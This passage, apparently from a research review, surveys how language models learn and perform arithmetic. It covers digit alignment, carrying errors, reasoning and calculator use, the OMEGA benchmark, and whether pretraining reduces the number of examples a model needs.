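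In one experiment, the two related tasks were adding each column while ignoring the carries, and marking the places where a carry arrives. For 478 + 256, the answers are 624 and 110, which combine to give 734. The model had therefore been trained on everything a 32-digit sum requires, but not on any 32-digit sums. Training on 32-digit subtraction also helped, probably because it lines up digits in the same way. Copying the first of two long numbers did not help, so long inputs alone were not enough. Results also varied considerably between runs that differed only in their starting parameters.

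These experiments still needed long examples of a closely related task. In a second set, Cai and colleagues tested pretraining on ordinary text and code. They took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small open language model, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each on short sums with reversed digits. The model could do almost none of these sums beforehand. Versions with more pretraining could handle longer sums after fine-tuning. The same was true of a maze task in which every symbol for a location was new to the model.

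This is good evidence that pretraining teaches something reusable, although it measures the length gained rather than the examples saved. Other results suggest the benefit is limited. The pretrained model in *Scaffolding learning* still needed hundreds of thousands of arithmetic problems, and training Hua and colleagues' model on one algorithm helped it little on other tasks.

### Answers given at once

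A large model can answer a calculation problem immediately, write out its reasoning first, or use a calculator. Only the first two show what the model itself can calculate, and they give very different results.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest n for which it solves every problem of size n or smaller. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, told to answer with only the integer, was right on all 15,876 products with factors from 1 to 126. Its first failure was 127 × 82, for which it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414.

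GPT-5.2 could reliably determine parity only for strings of up to four digits. It wrongly answered that 11000 contains an odd number of ones. A small transformer that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained from scratch learned parity for five-digit strings from 19 examples, so pretraining on vast amounts of text had not given GPT-5.2 a rule that a specialised model can learn from very little data. Parity is an unusual task, though, and few texts provide practice in it.

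A single error ends a horizon, so the measure is strict but unstable. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the multiplication horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on how the researcher worded the question. But checking every small problem exposes gaps that a random sample could easily miss. Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters both scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42.

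Sato also used the Qwen2.5 models to look for a shift from recalling answers to applying rules as models get larger. In the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accuracy on a multiplication problem had a correlation of 0.27 with frequency statistics from a large collection of web text. The correlation fell to 0.04 in the largest. The errors changed too. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 42 for 1 × 21, as if it had recalled 2 × 21. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,006 for 34 × 29, which is 986. That error looks like a slip in carrying, since the last digit is right. The drop in correlation is only modest evidence of a shift, because the correlation was weak even in the smallest model, but the errors also suggest one.

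*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Gemma 3 27B on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 sums at each length. All of the models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. They were told to write just the answer, but some can reason out of sight before they reply, so the instruction may not have limited how they calculated.

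Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first, the model misaligned the numbers, adding them as if one had shifted sideways. In the second, it carried from a column that totaled 9 or failed to carry from one that totaled 10. These carrying errors were roughly independent of each other, so longer sums are more likely to contain at least one.

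The misalignment matched how each model's tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and the model was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini models by one. Lining up digits was also the main obstacle for small transformers trained from scratch, and pretraining on far more data had not removed it from the large models.

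Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, asked whether some failures come from misreading the problem. They presented 10,000 multiplication problems as text, as images and, where possible, as audio to models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured difficulty by a simple product:

load = total number of digits × number of nonzero digits

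The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Above a load of 100, accuracy was often close to zero. The models still identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so the difficulty was mostly in the calculation. Because the comparison was between input formats, it does not show how much written reasoning would have helped.

Balter and colleagues also fine-tuned two Qwen models to follow one method, such as long multiplication or splitting a factor into parts. This made the models less accurate. The researchers suggest that the original models already choose between several methods, depending on the numbers.

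### Answers with written reasoning

The results for the newest models are much better. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test that its author updated in June 2026, gave models seven multiplication problems, five times each. The problems ranged from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 correctly. In May 2025, no model had solved the hardest problem.

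That improvement is less certain than it looks. The earlier version of the test checked answers to the last problem against a rounded value, so it could have marked an exact answer wrong, and the author did not rerun the older models. The author also does not say whether the models could reason at length or use a calculator. The test has only seven fixed problems, one of which uses a well-known pair of numbers, so it cannot show that a model multiplies reliably.

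*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) provides firmer support with a larger test of 220 problems, fixed in advance, with 20 at each length. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Every language model received the same prompt and could write up to 32,768 tokens.

| Model | Right answers out of 220 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
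| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Five models with openly available parameters | 149 to 199 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 23 without written reasoning, 3 with it |

The top three models got every product right, including those of two 20-digit numbers. All their errors were on sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers. The 40 sums of those lengths contain 26,000 columns. If each of GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers came from one wrong column, it made about one error in 8,700 columns. A model that relied on remembered answers could not be nearly this accurate. But the three wrong answers looked just like the right ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol had plenty of its token allowance left when it gave them.

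The open models failed mostly because they ran out of tokens on the longest problems. The smallest model did worse with written reasoning than without it, so writing out the reasoning helps only if the model can carry out the steps it writes.

These scores are far higher than those Bie and colleagues found, but the two tests differ in the age of the models and how much they could write, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from written reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't prevent every error. Sato found that GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode often judged one short string of unbalanced brackets to be balanced.

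A model might do well on addition and multiplication because both are common in its training text. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, therefore tested procedures that no textbook contains. Each prompt gave two numbers and a random list of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps, some of which used results from several steps earlier. A short one might run:

S₁ = 3, S₂ = 2

S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 5

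S₄ = S₃ − S₂ = 3

S₅ = S₄ / S₂ = 1.5

S₆ = S₅ × S₃ = 7.5

The models received the instructions without the results and had to return the last value, showing their work. Across 15 open models and 55,000 examples, average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. The models ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to about a trillion, and the largest were Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b. The study included none of the leading commercial models, and newer ones may do better.

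Part of the fall in accuracy is unrelated to following steps. Repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10^190, and accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. On problems whose values all stayed below 100, accuracy fell less, from 60% to 34%. At 95 steps, 43% of the failures were missing or unreadable answers. gpt-oss-120b often answered without writing its steps, so some of its results should be counted as immediate answers.

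Even so, the models had trouble with the procedure itself. For the ten models that usually showed their work, Panda and colleagues checked each step against the model's own earlier results. On average, the models completed 89% of the steps before their first mistake in 5-step procedures, but only 28% in 95-step procedures. Most first mistakes were arithmetic errors, but using the wrong value or skipping a step became more common as procedures got longer. The models were given the complete rule, so a shortage of examples of it can't explain the failures.

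### Answers by calculator

A calculator or program avoids most of these errors. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was much more accurate than the other models because it usually wrote a short program to add the numbers. It still failed occasionally when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result. A correct answer reached this way shows that the model can turn a question into code, but not that it has learned to add.

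In Mohsenvand's own system, a small pretrained model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, calculates every digit, while an ordinary program lays out the problem, moves from column to column and writes down what the model returns. At each step, the model receives only three cells of the page. For addition, these hold two digits and a carry, and either digit may be blank, which gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs. These are the 200 entries of the addition table plus the cases with a blank. Multiplication, division and the other operations bring the total to 2,446.

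The model trained on all of these views and got every one right. Because each step depends only on the current view, getting every view right guarantees a correct answer at any length, provided the program around the model works correctly. The system solved all 220 problems in the comparison.

The model did so with very few distinct examples, but training covered every case, so it did not have to infer a rule from only some of them. The program supplied the alignment and repetition that are hard for transformers. Pretraining contributed little to the table itself. Before this training, the model got 12 of the 2,446 views right, and all 12 only required copying a digit. With eight solved examples in the prompt, it got 158 of 2,380 right.

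### New kinds of problem

Long calculations test whether a model can keep applying a familiar method. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that also tests whether a model can combine methods in new ways and solve problems that call for a different method. Programs generate the problems from 40 templates in areas from arithmetic to geometry, and each template has several levels of difficulty.

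The hardest kind withholds the idea that makes a problem manageable. In one case, the training problems ask for the solutions of equations with whole-number coefficients, which a solver can find by testing a list of candidate fractions. A test problem is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no such solution. Substituting x = t − 2/t makes most of the terms cancel and leaves

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

This is a quadratic equation in t⁵, with solutions 8 and −4. Taking t⁵ = 8 gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. Someone who only practises the list of fractions has no reason to try this substitution.

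Sun and colleagues first tested four reasoning models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Accuracy fell from close to perfect towards zero as problems became more complex. Arithmetic errors were only part of the cause. On one matrix task, calculation made up about 65% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at the easiest level but below 40% at the hardest, where guesses about the answer took its place. Models sometimes found the right answer and then rejected it after further reasoning.

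The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, on 1,000 problems at a time with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers without showing it how to reach them. The results differed sharply between the three kinds of generalisation:

- **Harder problems of the same type:** Accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 61 points at the training levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 only from 6% to 10%. Even training on levels 1 to 4 left it at 3% at level 5.
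- **Combinations of two practised skills:** The model often improved greatly on each skill but gained little on problems that needed both. Practice in greatest common divisors and in solving polynomials gave no gain on problems that combined them.
- **Problems that need a new method:** Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. On one matrix task, it fell by 30 points from 70%, apparently because training had strengthened a method that did not suit the new problems.

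A thousand problems were therefore enough for large gains on some tasks, far fewer than transformers trained from scratch often needed. The models had evidently learned much of what they needed during pretraining. But the gains were largest when the test problems resembled the training problems, and combining skills remained difficult, as Thomm and colleagues had found with models trained from scratch.

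Later models score higher on the benchmark, but not close to the maximum. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, reports 50.8% for both Olmo 3-Think 32B and Qwen 3 VL 32B Thinking, 47.7% for Qwen 3 32B and 24.0% for Gemma 3 27B. These scores are from November 2025 and from medium-sized models, so they do not show how today's leading models would do. They also do not show which kind of generalisation has improved, because each is a single figure for the whole benchmark.

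### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems proved major open problems, which no one could have predicted from benchmarks of this kind. Bie and colleagues point out that mathematicians, from graduate students to Fields medalists, use these systems in their research even though the models make mistakes in long sums.

The proofs show very broad mathematical ability and would be hard to explain by resemblance to training problems. But they don't measure data efficiency, since nobody knows how many examples of each technique the models had seen. The models may also still make errors in simple sums. A system can try many approaches to a proof, and a computer can check the finished proof, so one success is enough even if most attempts fail, whereas a person who asks for a sum usually gets one unchecked answer.

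### A shared cost or a hidden one

Supporters of large models can argue that a model needs its pretraining data only once and can then apply what it learned to many tasks. SmolLM's improvement with more pretraining fits this view, as do the gains from 1,000 problems in *OMEGA*. A model that has learned to copy, look up earlier results and keep track of position does not have to learn these skills again for each new procedure. Pretraining may take trillions of tokens, but the same model can then write programs, prove theorems and multiply 20-digit numbers.

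Sceptics can reply that large pretrained models also need many examples, but that their training text is too large for anyone to count the relevant ones. Ai2 used a mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens for the main stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, with extra mathematics and code. If one token in a million belonged to a written sum, the model would have seen 5.9 million tokens of addition. Lee and colleagues' small model learned reversed three-digit addition from less than 1/150 as many symbols.

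For basic arithmetic, well-chosen examples can also replace a great deal of general pretraining text. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic with worked steps, based on an Indonesian teaching method that calculates from left to right. The model solved more than 80% of unseen problems, which was competitive with much larger pretrained models.

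Both accounts could be true, each for different tasks. A model's training data may contain millions of sums and hardly any parity problems, which would fit GPT-5.2's performance when it had to answer at once. To tell which account applies to a task, researchers need to know what the training data contained. Outsiders can't check this for most commercial models, but Ai2 has published all of Olmo 3's training data, along with a tool that links the model's answers to matching passages. Even then, counting written sums would miss the examples of arithmetic in price lists, tables and program code.

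A more direct test would use a new procedure in unfamiliar symbols, so that no training text could contain examples of it. Researchers could measure the minimal sample size N* for versions of an open model saved at different points in pretraining, and compare it with N* for the same network trained from scratch. If N* fell steadily as pretraining went on, even for procedures unlike anything in the text, then pretraining on other material would be replacing some of the examples a new procedure needs. If N* fell only for procedures that resemble common ones, much of the apparent reduction would come from examples the model had already seen. Cai and colleagues' maze experiment comes closest to this test, since all the location symbols were new, but it measured how far the model could extend the task, not how many examples it needed.
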